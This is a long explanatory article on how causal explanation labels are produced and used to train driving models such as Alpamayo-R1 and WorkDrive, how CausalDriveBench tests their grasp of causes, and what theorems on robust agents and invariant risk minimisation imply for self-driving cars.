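Roelofs and colleagues used people's labels of influential road users mainly to test prediction networks, but such labels can also serve as training data. A person or a language model labels a recorded scene with an explanation of what made the driver act, and a network learns to produce that explanation along with the driver's path. Each label records the causal links for a single moment, such as one from a braking van to the ego vehicle's speed, so nobody has to draw a causal graph of traffic in general.

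Human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour go back at least to BDD-X, a small dataset from 2018. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises the datasets that followed because many of their explanations give vague advice, such as to be cautious, or mention background facts, such as sunny weather, that did not affect the driver. Labellers who had watched the whole clip also sometimes explained an action by something that happened after it. The paper calls this "causal confusion", although it differs from the causal confusion that imitation learning produces.

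### From a video clip to a labelled cause

NVIDIA's alternative is the Chain of Causation dataset, with labels for 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA first uses rules to search recordings for clips in which the car makes an identifiable decision, and only those clips get labels. In 11 types of scene, the car reacts to an event, such as another vehicle cutting in, and in five others it assesses what may lie ahead, for example while waiting for a gap to change lanes.

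Each clip then needs a keyframe, the moment that divides it into past and future. When the car reacts to an event, the keyframe is usually about half a second before the car starts to brake, accelerate or steer. A human labeller first watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and lists what could influence the driver. The labeller then watches the next six seconds as well, rejects the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and identifies the driver's first decision after the keyframe. They then write a short explanation that connects the decision to causes from the list.

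NVIDIA's researchers fixed in advance the list of decisions that a cause can lead to. Seven concern speed, such as following the vehicle ahead or yielding, and eight concern steering, such as changing lanes or moving over slightly within the lane. A labeller can choose at most one of each. For the causes, the researchers suggest categories, including road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route, but labellers can add others.

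### One scene, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a white van towards a junction. The times are invented.

| Time in clip | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.0 s | the traffic light turns red |
| 10.8 s | the van starts to brake |
| 11.2 s | keyframe |
| 11.7 s | the ego vehicle starts to brake |
| 13.0 s | a pedestrian steps onto the crossing |
| 15.5 s | the ego vehicle stops behind the van |

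The labeller watches from 9.2 to 11.2 seconds and lists the slowing van and the red light. They then watch up to 17.2 seconds, see the car stop, and choose "lead obstacle following" for speed and "lane keeping" for steering. Someone who had watched the whole clip from the start might have given the pedestrian as the reason for stopping, but the labeller can't because the pedestrian appeared after the keyframe.

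The remaining possible causes are the van and the light. Under NVIDIA's rules, labellers prefer the most immediate cause and treat a red light as a background condition unless the car is first in the queue. The labeller would therefore write something like "Slow down and stop behind the white van because it is braking." A second labeller checks the explanation, and experienced auditors also review 10% to 20% of all human labels.

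The red light affects the van and the van affects the ego vehicle, but the label records only the second effect. Without the van, the ego vehicle would still have had to stop, a few metres further on. The label omits this, so the network has to learn about red lights from clips in which the ego vehicle is at the front of the queue.

The rule about the past prevents one kind of error, but an event can precede an action without causing it. Labellers infer the driver's reasons from outside, and this driver may have been watching the light all along. The rule can also exclude a real cause. If a driver brakes 0.4 seconds after a child runs into the road, the keyframe falls 0.1 seconds before the child appears. A cause from more than two seconds earlier, such as a sign the car has already passed, also falls outside the window. If nothing in the window explains the decision, labellers mark the cause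 as unobserved.

### Most of the labels come from language models

People checked only about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. These models receive two video frames per second, the car's path and a list of its small actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". Rules derive these actions from the recorded path and place the keyframe where one action changes to another. The instructions tell the language model to look for causes in the first two seconds and to use the later footage only to identify the decision.

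NVIDIA's researchers assessed the labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, such as whether the stated cause explained the decision. Its answers agreed with people's 92% of the time. Structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. Scores presumably can't exceed 100%, so the free-form explanations scored below 43%. But the questions were about explicit decisions and causes, which only the structured format requires. GPT-5 had also helped to write labels of the kind it was judging.

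### What the network learns from an explanation

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model. It receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, writes an explanation, and then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds. Training raises the joint probability of the labelled explanation and the recorded path, which splits into two parts:

log P(explanation, path | scene) = log P(explanation | scene) + log P(path | scene, explanation)

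The first part rewards the network for reproducing the label, and the second rewards it for predicting the path given both the scene and the explanation. Neither part forces the predicted path to depend on the explanation, so the network can ignore its own text without penalty if the images and recent motion are enough to predict the path.

For its headline results, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline that learned from the same clips but produced only a path. On hard scenes, Alpamayo-R1's planning error was up to 12% lower. In simulations of 75 difficult 20-second scenes, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users.

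| | Path only | Explanation and path |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| The same, ignoring encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The reduction in off-road events is fairly convincing. The 25% reduction in close encounters amounts to less than one scene in 75 and is well within the margins of error. The last row shows practically no difference. As in the *DriveMLP* tests, other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting to the car.

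### Which comparisons isolate the causes

The simulated test can't show whether the causes in the explanations made the difference, because writing any useful text before the path might have helped. A comparison on recorded driving comes closer, because it includes a model that wrote the list of small actions, which contains no causes, before its path. The table gives the average distance in metres, over six seconds, between the recorded path and the nearest of six proposed paths.

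| Test | Path only | Small actions and path | Explanation and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, small model given the route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Hard scenes, small model given the route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

On hard scenes, the small actions alone account for about half of the improvement. The explanations reduce the remaining error by 6%, compared with 2% to 3% on ordinary scenes. The advantage appears in every row, which is encouraging, but *Alpamayo-R1* gives no margins of error for these figures.

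Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the causes, because an explanation also contains the driver's decision. "Yield, then continue straight" gives more information about the next six seconds than "gentle decelerate" does, whatever the reason for yielding. A stricter test would train one model on the decisions alone and another on explanations that pair each decision with a cause from a different scene where the driver made the same decision. If the two models planned equally well, the causes would have contributed nothing.

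### Rewarding the explanation

After this training, NVIDIA's researchers applied reinforcement learning with several rewards. A large reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. Rules checked whether the behaviour described in the text matched the path. Further rewards favoured paths that were close to the expert's, smooth and free of collisions.

| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
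|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With rewards for explanations and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only the explanations made them much better, but they matched the path less often than before, and the path itself got slightly worse. A network can therefore learn to give better explanations without driving in line with them.

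The matching reward corrects this only in part, because it concerns the behaviour and not the cause. If the car slows down, "slowing for the van" and "slowing for the pedestrian" both match. The grade compares the stated cause with the label, but no reward depends on whether that cause affected the path. The grades and matching scores were training targets, so their rise mainly confirms that the training worked.

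### WorkDrive and roadworks

Causal labels should be especially useful where familiar cues mislead, such as at roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models detect these objects but tend to explain the scene in terms of familiar things such as traffic lights.

Researchers adapted NVIDIA's labelling method to recorded drives through roadworks and used language models for all the labelling. Vision programs first listed the objects in each frame, with their positions and relative distances. A language model used this list to choose from 28 decisions, identify causes from the keyframe and two earlier frames, and combine them into an explanation. GPT-5.2 then rated the labels, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10.

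They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. Errors are in pixels because the recordings give paths as positions in the camera image.

| Model's output | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.7% |
| Explanation and path | 11.87 | 12.3% |
| Explanation, steering action and path | 11.01 | 11.5% |
| The same, with a reward for matching | 10.68 | 7.0% |

Jiang and colleagues credit their causal reasoning with a 9.0% reduction in error, but the explanations alone reduced it by only 1.9%. The rest came when the model also had to state one of five steering actions, such as "steer left", before giving its path. When a smaller language model wrote the labels without the object list, explanations alone brought no improvement. The researchers didn't test the steering action without an explanation, so the explanations may have been unnecessary. NVIDIA's results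 also suggest that stating an intended action accounts for much of the improvement.

Every figure in the table is open-loop, and 12 pixels can cover a few centimetres near the car and a much greater distance far from it. The matching reward raised agreement between the stated steering action and the path from 80% to 100%. A model can raise agreement by changing either its stated action or its steering, but the lower path error suggests that the steering improved too.

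A less obvious flaw is that the object list separates objects "on the path" from peripheral ones using a corridor around the route the car later took. If a barrier closes the lane and the car steers well clear of it, the corridor follows the car, so the barrier counts as peripheral even though it caused the manoeuvre. A cone that the car passed closely counts as being on the path, whether or not the driver responded to it. Information about the future therefore influences the choice of causes, despite the restriction to past images. The trained model never receives the list, so this doesn't inflate its score directly, but the model may have learned from labels that favour the wrong objects.

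### Questions about causes

Chembu and colleagues directly tested whether driving models can identify which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* contains 7,285 questions about 815 moments in the nuScenes recordings. For example, a model might have to predict whether removing a parked van would change the car's behaviour. A third of the questions concern active objects, a fifth dormant ones (which could become active after a single move), and almost half distractors.

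About five-sixths of the questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options, so guessing would get 0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25% = 45.8% of them right. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that answer questions about images. The table shows some of the results, with each model's average path error over three seconds of ordinary driving.

| Model | Type | Correct answers | Path error |
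|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | general-purpose | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | driving | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | driving | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| WiseAD | driving | 39.4% | 2.91 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | driving | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
| OmniDrive | driving | 24.1% | 5.39 m |

Cosmos-Reason-2 had the best score of all 13 models. NVIDIA built Alpamayo-1.5, another model in the Alpamayo series, on a Cosmos-Reason model, so training for driving seems to have lowered its score by almost 34 percentage points. The drop is striking because NVIDIA trained the series on causal explanations.

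Part of the loss may be in the ability to answer questions rather than in the understanding of causes. The scoring looks for "yes", "no" or a letter and counts anything else as wrong. Four models scored below chance, which suggests that something besides a lack of understanding lowered their scores. Another driving model, Orion, got every multiple-choice question wrong, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to the format of its answers. Format can't fully explain Alpamayo-1.5's result, though, because two language models also graded the reasoning in the answers from 0 to 2, and they gave Alpamayo-1.5 0.71 and Cosmos-Reason-2 1.19.

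Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for matching text to path may have tied the model's explanations to ordinary driving and penalised reasoning about unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose reward for correct answers does not depend on its path, scored only 2.3 points below its general-purpose counterpart. The hypothesis is based on three differently trained models, and nobody has retrained one of them with another's reward.

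The content of the training labels might also matter. On average, the driving models did 6.8 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models did 6.5 points worse. Chain of Causation explanations mention only things that influenced the decision, so they provide many examples of causes and few, if any, of conspicuous objects labelled as irrelevant.

Across the 13 models, correct answers and path error were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The comparison also mixes models of very different designs. Low path error does not guarantee good answers, but the comparison does not establish that learning about causes is useless for driving.

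### Whether the text steers the car

Chembu and colleagues also gave the models changed premises, such as a different traffic light, and compared their new paths with 1,000 reference paths. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD adapted best, changing its path suitably in 49% of cases, compared with 17% for Alpamayo-1.5, although WiseAD had answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

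The reference paths are synthetic, because nobody can record what a driver would have done. A language model placed each path point by point while a program checked for collisions, lane position and feasible movement. The researchers discarded 177 of the 1,177 paths after a further check. The remaining 1,000 are possible responses, but not the only sensible ones. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking one second earlier than the reference, it stops 10 metres short of it and gets a large error, even though it was more careful. In 791 of the 1,000 cases, the model has to work out how the car would have moved over the previous two seconds, which driving models are not trained to do.

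A smaller experiment tested how the explanation affects a model's path. In one scene, the ego vehicle was accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's explanation with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly changed. It remained the same even when the researchers hid the camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, leaving only the text as input. OpenREAD's path changed with the text only when the researchers hid the images.

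This does not contradict NVIDIA's finding that text and path matched in more than 80% of cases. The matching score measures an association between the text and path the model produces, while replacing the text is an intervention that tests whether the text affects the path. If the scene determines both, they will usually match even if the text has no effect on the path.

One scene is very little evidence. Ignoring the text was also sometimes the right response, since it would be dangerous for a car to brake because its text mentioned a red light while its cameras showed a green one. But that danger doesn't explain why the path stayed the same with the cameras hidden. The experiment needs repeating on hundreds of scenes, including some where the images are ambiguous and a true explanation could help.

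If the result holds up, the labels could still be useful. Learning to write explanations may teach the network to represent the right objects, which would improve its paths whether or not it uses the text. NVIDIA could check this by training a model on explanations and then having it drive without writing them. Writing the text takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each decision, so leaving it out would make decisions much faster. But if the text had no influence on the path, a crash investigator could not rely on it to find out why the car braked.

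### What the corrections show about automatic labelling

The graphs behind *CausalDriveBench* are the best available evidence on whether language models can label causes in traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 drew the graphs by following ten detailed decision procedures, and reviewers corrected 46% of the graphs. The researchers also wrote rules to repair recurring mistakes automatically, which changed 69% of the graphs. One rule relabels every road user behind the ego vehicle as a distractor.

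The share of wrong labels can be much lower than the 46% of graphs that were corrected. If a graph contains ten labels and each has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. A 6% error rate might be tolerable in training data if the errors were random, because they would partly cancel out over many scenes.

The language model's errors were systematic, as it tended to treat visible objects as causes. Reviewers changed 1,739 supposed causes into distractors and only 314 distractors into causes. They also removed 2,054 arrows to the ego vehicle and added 527. A network trained on the uncorrected graphs would learn the same bias, and more labels from the same source would only reinforce it.

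Some of the imbalance may come from the review, because reviewers started from the language model's graph, and it is easier to delete a doubtful arrow than to notice a missing one. On a separate sample of 50 scenes, two people labelled the causes without seeing any graph. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for active objects and 0.63 for dormant ones. People find it hard to judge whether a pedestrian is about to step out, so when a language model disagrees with a reviewer about a dormant object, the model isn't always wrong.

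The 46% figure doesn't transfer directly to NVIDIA's data because Chembu and colleagues asked for the status of every relevant object in the scene. NVIDIA's labellers need only the few causes closest to the decision, which leaves less room for surplus arrows. But a language model choosing one cause from several might regularly pick the van over the light, or the light over the pedestrian, and each explanation would still sound reasonable on its own. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the pattern by comparing many scenes with the same decision than by checking explanations one at a time.

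## What theory says about causal models and changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any system that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. A larger network would therefore still need such a model to stay reliable across those shifts. The result is more general than the 2019 argument by de Haan and colleagues that an imitating policy is most robust when it relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions.

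### The theorem

The theorem concerns a single decision by an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The agent observes some variables in its environment, chooses an action D, and then receives a utility U, a number that depends on D and the environment. The environment has a causal graph, in which each variable has a probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ) of taking the value vᵢ when its direct causes have the values paᵢ.

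A shift, written σ, changes the environment through local interventions. Each replaces a variable's value v with f(v), regardless of the other variables. Examples include holding a traffic light at red, swapping red and green, and adding 5 kilometres an hour to a car's speed. A shift can also be a mixture, which picks one of several local interventions at random with fixed probabilities.

Regret is the utility that an agent loses by not using the best possible policy. The theorem assumes that the agent's policy for each shift, π_σ, keeps the regret below a bound δ:

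E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy for σ] − δ, for every mixture σ of local interventions

An observer who knows the utility function and can look up the agent's policy for every shift can then calculate a causal model with probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The model covers every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables, including those the agent can't observe.

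The theorem also requires that no single policy is best in every environment, because an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its surroundings. In addition, the agent's action must not change any part of the environment that affects the utility. Even then, the theorem has exceptions in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcome but never its average.

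The theorem shows that the policies, taken together, contain enough information to determine a causal model, but not that the network stores a graph or uses one when it acts.

### How a change of prediction reveals an arrow

Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, work through a case with two yes-or-no variables, using numbers that would also fit a traffic light and an approaching car. Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.3 on green and 0.9 on red. A system predicts whether the car will brake, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It has no sensors and receives only a description of the shift in conditions. An observer sees the system's predictions but doesn't know the two probabilities, or whether the light affects the car at all.

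The observer first holds the light at green, and the system predicts that the car won't brake. The observer then mixes in a second shift that forces the car to brake. With probability q, the light is green and the car does as it likes. Otherwise the car brakes. This gives

P(car doesn't brake) = 0.7 × q

A perfect system changes its prediction when this probability is 0.5, which happens at q = 5/7, or about 0.714. The observer tries many values of q, finds the change at 0.714, and calculates 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.7, so the car brakes 30% of the time on green.

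Next, the observer holds the light at red and mixes in a shift that prevents braking. The probability of braking is 0.9 × q, so the prediction changes at q = 5/9, and the observer calculates a braking rate of 0.5 / (5/9) = 0.9. Since the two braking rates differ, there is an arrow from the light to the car. There can't be an arrow from the car to the light, because the graph has no loops.

If the light is normally red 30% of the time, the car brakes in 48% of cases overall. Because that is less than half, a system without this arrow would predict "won't brake", and would keep doing so after learning that the light was stuck on red. It would then be right 10% of the time, when it could have been right 90% of the time.

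In a larger graph, the same procedure works backwards from the utility. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains intuitively that to control the utility under all sorts of disturbances, an agent has to know what affects it, then what affects those things, and so on up the graph.

The observer's estimates are less precise when the system is imperfect. With a regret bound of 0.1, the system could change its prediction anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79 when the light is green. The observer could then estimate the braking rate at anywhere from 22% to 36% on green and from 82% to 100% on red. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still detect the arrow. If the true rates were 30% and 35%, the ranges would overlap and the observer would miss it. Richens and Everitt likewise find that weak causal links can disappear from the recovered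 graph as the regret grows.

They also conclude that a method must determine which way the causal arrows point to guarantee low regret under all these shifts. If its data fit two causal graphs equally well, as recorded traffic often does, it can't give that guarantee without further assumptions, however many hours of driving it learns from.

### How much of this applies to a car

The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has happened. Richens and Everitt point out that this only makes the task easier. An agent that copes without the information would also cope with it, by ignoring it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. In the traffic-light example, though, no system could cope without the information, because one fixed prediction can't be right both when a shift forces the car to brake and when a shift prevents it from braking. A real car would have to infer the shift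 from its sensors, and the theorem doesn't cover how to do this.

A bigger obstacle is the number of shifts. A local intervention can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, reverse it, fix it at yes or fix it at no. Ten variables therefore allow 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, before counting mixtures of them. Many will never happen on a road, such as reversing every traffic light while forcing all pedestrians to stand still. A car that has proved reliable in rain, at dusk and in three new cities has met only a tiny part of the theorem's condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

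So a good safety record doesn't establish that a car has learned a causal model. The theorem does imply that a system without an approximately correct model must do badly under at least one shift in the set, but that might be the shift that reverses all the lights. The set also omits some changes that matter on real roads, because Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the list of variables itself, such as the arrival of a new kind of vehicle.

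The condition that the action must not affect the environment is the hardest to reconcile with driving. A network that only predicts other cars' paths satisfies it, but a planner doesn't. When the ego vehicle brakes, the driver behind has to react, and that reaction helps determine whether there is a collision. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove the condition, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of their result without it. This workshop paper gives driving as an example, since an autonomous car can affect lane occupancy, traffic flow and other drivers' behaviour.

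The workshop version has its own limitations, because it requires perfect policies and an observer who already knows how the variables that the action directly affects will respond. In a model with a single time step, those variables would include the reaction of the driver behind, which is probably what a planner most needs to learn. With several time steps, the observer only has to know the effects within the same step. People take a fraction of a second to react, so with short steps the observer could infer the following driver's response instead of assuming it.

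### Agents that pursue a series of goals

Driving also involves many decisions in a row. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment stays the same and the goals change. If the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, its policy determines the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

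√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be to get a driver to open a gap at least 60 times in 100 attempts, and the other to get the driver to refuse more than 40 times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice is evidence about the probability of a gap. Repeating the choice with different numbers narrows the estimate.

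Suppose the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, and a following driver brakes in response with probability 0.9. The error limit for that probability is 0.15 with 10-step goals and 0.045 with 100-step goals. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the limit with 100-step goals is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent could therefore be very competent by this standard and still contain almost no information about rare events, which cause many of the worst crashes.

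When goals have only one step, it may be impossible to recover any information about these probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that reaches immediate goals perfectly whatever the probabilities are. They also tested less competent agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

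The model in this theorem predicts what follows an action, but it may leave out some causal links. If two variables change within the same time step, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other, though it may need to know if conditions change. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

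Two of the theorem's assumptions fit driving poorly. The first is that the agent observes the whole environment, but a car can't see behind a parked van. Goyal and Yadav extend the result to partly hidden environments in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, but they assume that the environment resets between episodes. The second is that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a car can't return from a fatal crash to the moment before it.

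### A correct model can still lead to a bad decision

Richens and Everitt prove the converse, that a causal model is enough for good decisions under any given shift. A correct model of all the relevant variables determines the best policy, and if the model has small errors, regret grows in proportion to them. But calculating the policy requires a description of the shift.

By the stopping-distance formula in the first section, a car that can see only 40 metres ahead can easily stop in time from 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road. On ice, it would have to slow to about 32 kilometres an hour, even if it reacted instantly. The formula is correct in both cases, but a car with a perfect causal model will still drive too fast if it doesn't know it is on ice.

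The car may be able to infer from wheel slip that there is ice. Suppose ice is present 1% of the time, and a light touch on the brakes makes a wheel slip 90% of the time on ice and 5% of the time on a dry road. After one slip, the probability of ice is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. After a second, independent slip, it is about 77%. A cautious planner would slow the car well before the probability got close to 100%.

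*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) adds this kind of inference to the partially observable Markov decision process, the planning framework for hidden states described earlier. The planner represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model and keeps a probability for every combination of state and shift. The value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms depend on, so those algorithms should still work in principle. But the planner can recognise only the shifts in its model, so if the model doesn't include ice, the planner can't infer ice from repeated slips.

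Causal structure may also help a car relearn after a change. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of one cause and one effect, and shows that the causal version adapts much faster when the change affects the cause. Similarly, CADY's predictions stayed more accurate than those of the other models when the robot's controls changed without warning, although the causal arrows it had learned were only approximate.

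### Inputs that mean the same thing everywhere

If a self-driving car can't identify the shift, it can instead use one rule everywhere, based on inputs that are equally informative in all conditions. Suppose a network has to judge whether an approaching car is slowing for a crossing. Its two inputs are whether a pedestrian is waiting, which can cause the approaching car to slow, and whether the car behind it is slowing, which is an effect of its slowing.

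In the invented figures below, a pedestrian is waiting half the time on the busy street. The approaching car slows with probability 0.8 if there is a pedestrian and 0.2 if there isn't, and the car behind does the same as the car in front 90% of the time. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Conditions | P(car slows, given a pedestrian) | P(car slows, given that the car behind is slowing) |
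|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrians only 10% of the time | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Light traffic, where the car behind matches only half the time | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A city where drivers slow for only 40% of pedestrians | 0.40 | 0.79 |

On the busy street, the car behind is a better guide than the pedestrian. It becomes less reliable when traffic is light or the mix of situations changes, such as when there are fewer pedestrians, while the pedestrian remains as good a guide as before.

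In the last row, the mechanism linking cause to outcome has changed. The network now predicts badly from the causal input, and the car behind is a much more reliable predictor. Using only causes as inputs protects a network against changes elsewhere in the graph, but not against changes in that mechanism.

*Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure takes data from several environments and tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the outcome depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It keeps only the inputs that appear in all the subsets that pass. With data from the first three rows, it would keep the pedestrian and reject the car behind. If the inputs include all the direct causes and no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism, with high probability every input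 it keeps is a direct cause.

Those conditions are hard to meet. If the fourth row were added to the data, no subset would pass. The procedure can also return nothing when the environments are too similar, because the empty subset then passes too. It also needs inputs such as "a pedestrian is waiting", which a camera image doesn't provide directly.

### Invariant risk minimisation and its critics

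Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (2019) to learn suitable features from raw data. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a final layer w turns the features into a prediction. Training solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. The first part is ordinary training. The condition requires that no environment would do better with a final layer of its own. Features based on the car behind fail, because the best prediction from them is 0.90 on the busy street and 0.50 in light traffic. Features based on the pedestrian pass.

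The condition is hard to compute, so in practice the method fixes the final layer at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that slightly scaling the predictions up or down would not improve them in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of this condition relative to accuracy.

The best-known experiment on invariant risk minimisation uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but 10% in the test data. An ordinary network classified 87.4% of the training images correctly and 17.1% of the test images. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% and 66.9%. This is an impressive result, but the experiment has a single misleading feature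 and two training environments designed to expose it.

The method needs more environments when there are more misleading inputs. Suppose the outcome is +1 if the car slows and −1 if it doesn't, and each of two misleading inputs equals the outcome times a multiplier, plus noise that is the same everywhere. The multipliers are 3 and 1 in the first town, and 1 and 2 in the second. Neither input is stable, but the first plus twice the second gives 3 + 2 = 5 in one town and 1 + 4 = 5 in the other, so this combination looks invariant. In a third town where the multipliers are 0 and −1, it gives −2, and the network predicts the opposite of what happens.

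*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves more generally that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization is certain to work only if there are more environments than misleading dimensions. The INTERACTION recordings that Ahmadi and colleagues used to test CRiTIC come from 11 sites. Even if every site counted as a separate environment, that would be enough for at most ten misleading dimensions, and a camera image could easily contain hundreds.

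For nonlinear networks, they show that the method can fail completely unless the test data resemble the training data. A network can use the stable features wherever it has training examples and the misleading ones everywhere else, and its penalty will be almost the same as if it used the stable features everywhere. This is a serious objection because the method is meant to handle data unlike those in training.

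*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) finds that the penalty in the practical version checks only one slope per environment, a much weaker requirement than the original condition. On simple problems closely related to the coloured digits, this version can select a predictor that does worse in new environments than one from ordinary training, even with unlimited data.

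Larger tests have also been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, compared it with many alternatives on seven image benchmarks in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

Defenders reply that the benefit depends on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary training does about as well when only the mix of inputs changes. When the inputs include effects of the outcome, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has, and the invariant method can come closer to the right answer. A second 2021 paper by Ahuja and other colleagues adds a penalty on the amount of information in the features and proves that this repairs some of the failures in linear classification.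 These replies make the method more plausible for problems like the car behind, but it still needs varied environments.

People also have to decide what counts as an environment. If they divide recordings by city, a relation that holds in every city but fails in snow will pass the test. Dividing the same recordings by weather could reveal the failure, if someone thought to include snow as a category and the recordings contain enough of it.

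## Hand-written rules and learned planners in unfamiliar conditions

Companies that run automated vehicles on public roads generally don't publish causal graphs for them. But if a planner follows a written rule, anyone who can see the rule can read its inputs as arrows into the car's action, as in the first section. This is an interpretation, since the engineers who wrote such rules mostly had no causal graph in mind. It suggests how hand-written and learned planners might fail in unfamiliar conditions. A rule will ignore anything it has no input for, while a learned planner may respond to something new in a way nobody chose.

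### What one rule can respond to

The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the first section, is a simple example. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to simulate traffic jams on German motorways. As before, the acceleration is

a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (G / g)²]

and the gap the driver wants is

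G = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

The new terms are the closing speed Δv, the minimum gap s₀, the time gap T and the comfortable braking b.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (v) and would like to do 20 (v₀). The car ahead is 30 metres away (g), and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. With s₀ at 2 metres, T at 1.5 seconds, the greatest acceleration a at 1 and b at 2 metres per second squared:

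- G = 2 + 22.5 + 75 / (2√2) ≈ 51 metres
- acceleration = 1 − 0.75⁴ − (51 / 30)² ≈ 1 − 0.32 − 2.89 ≈ −2.2 metres per second squared

The car brakes moderately. If the gap were not closing, G would be 24.5 metres and the acceleration almost zero, so the braking here comes entirely from the closing speed.

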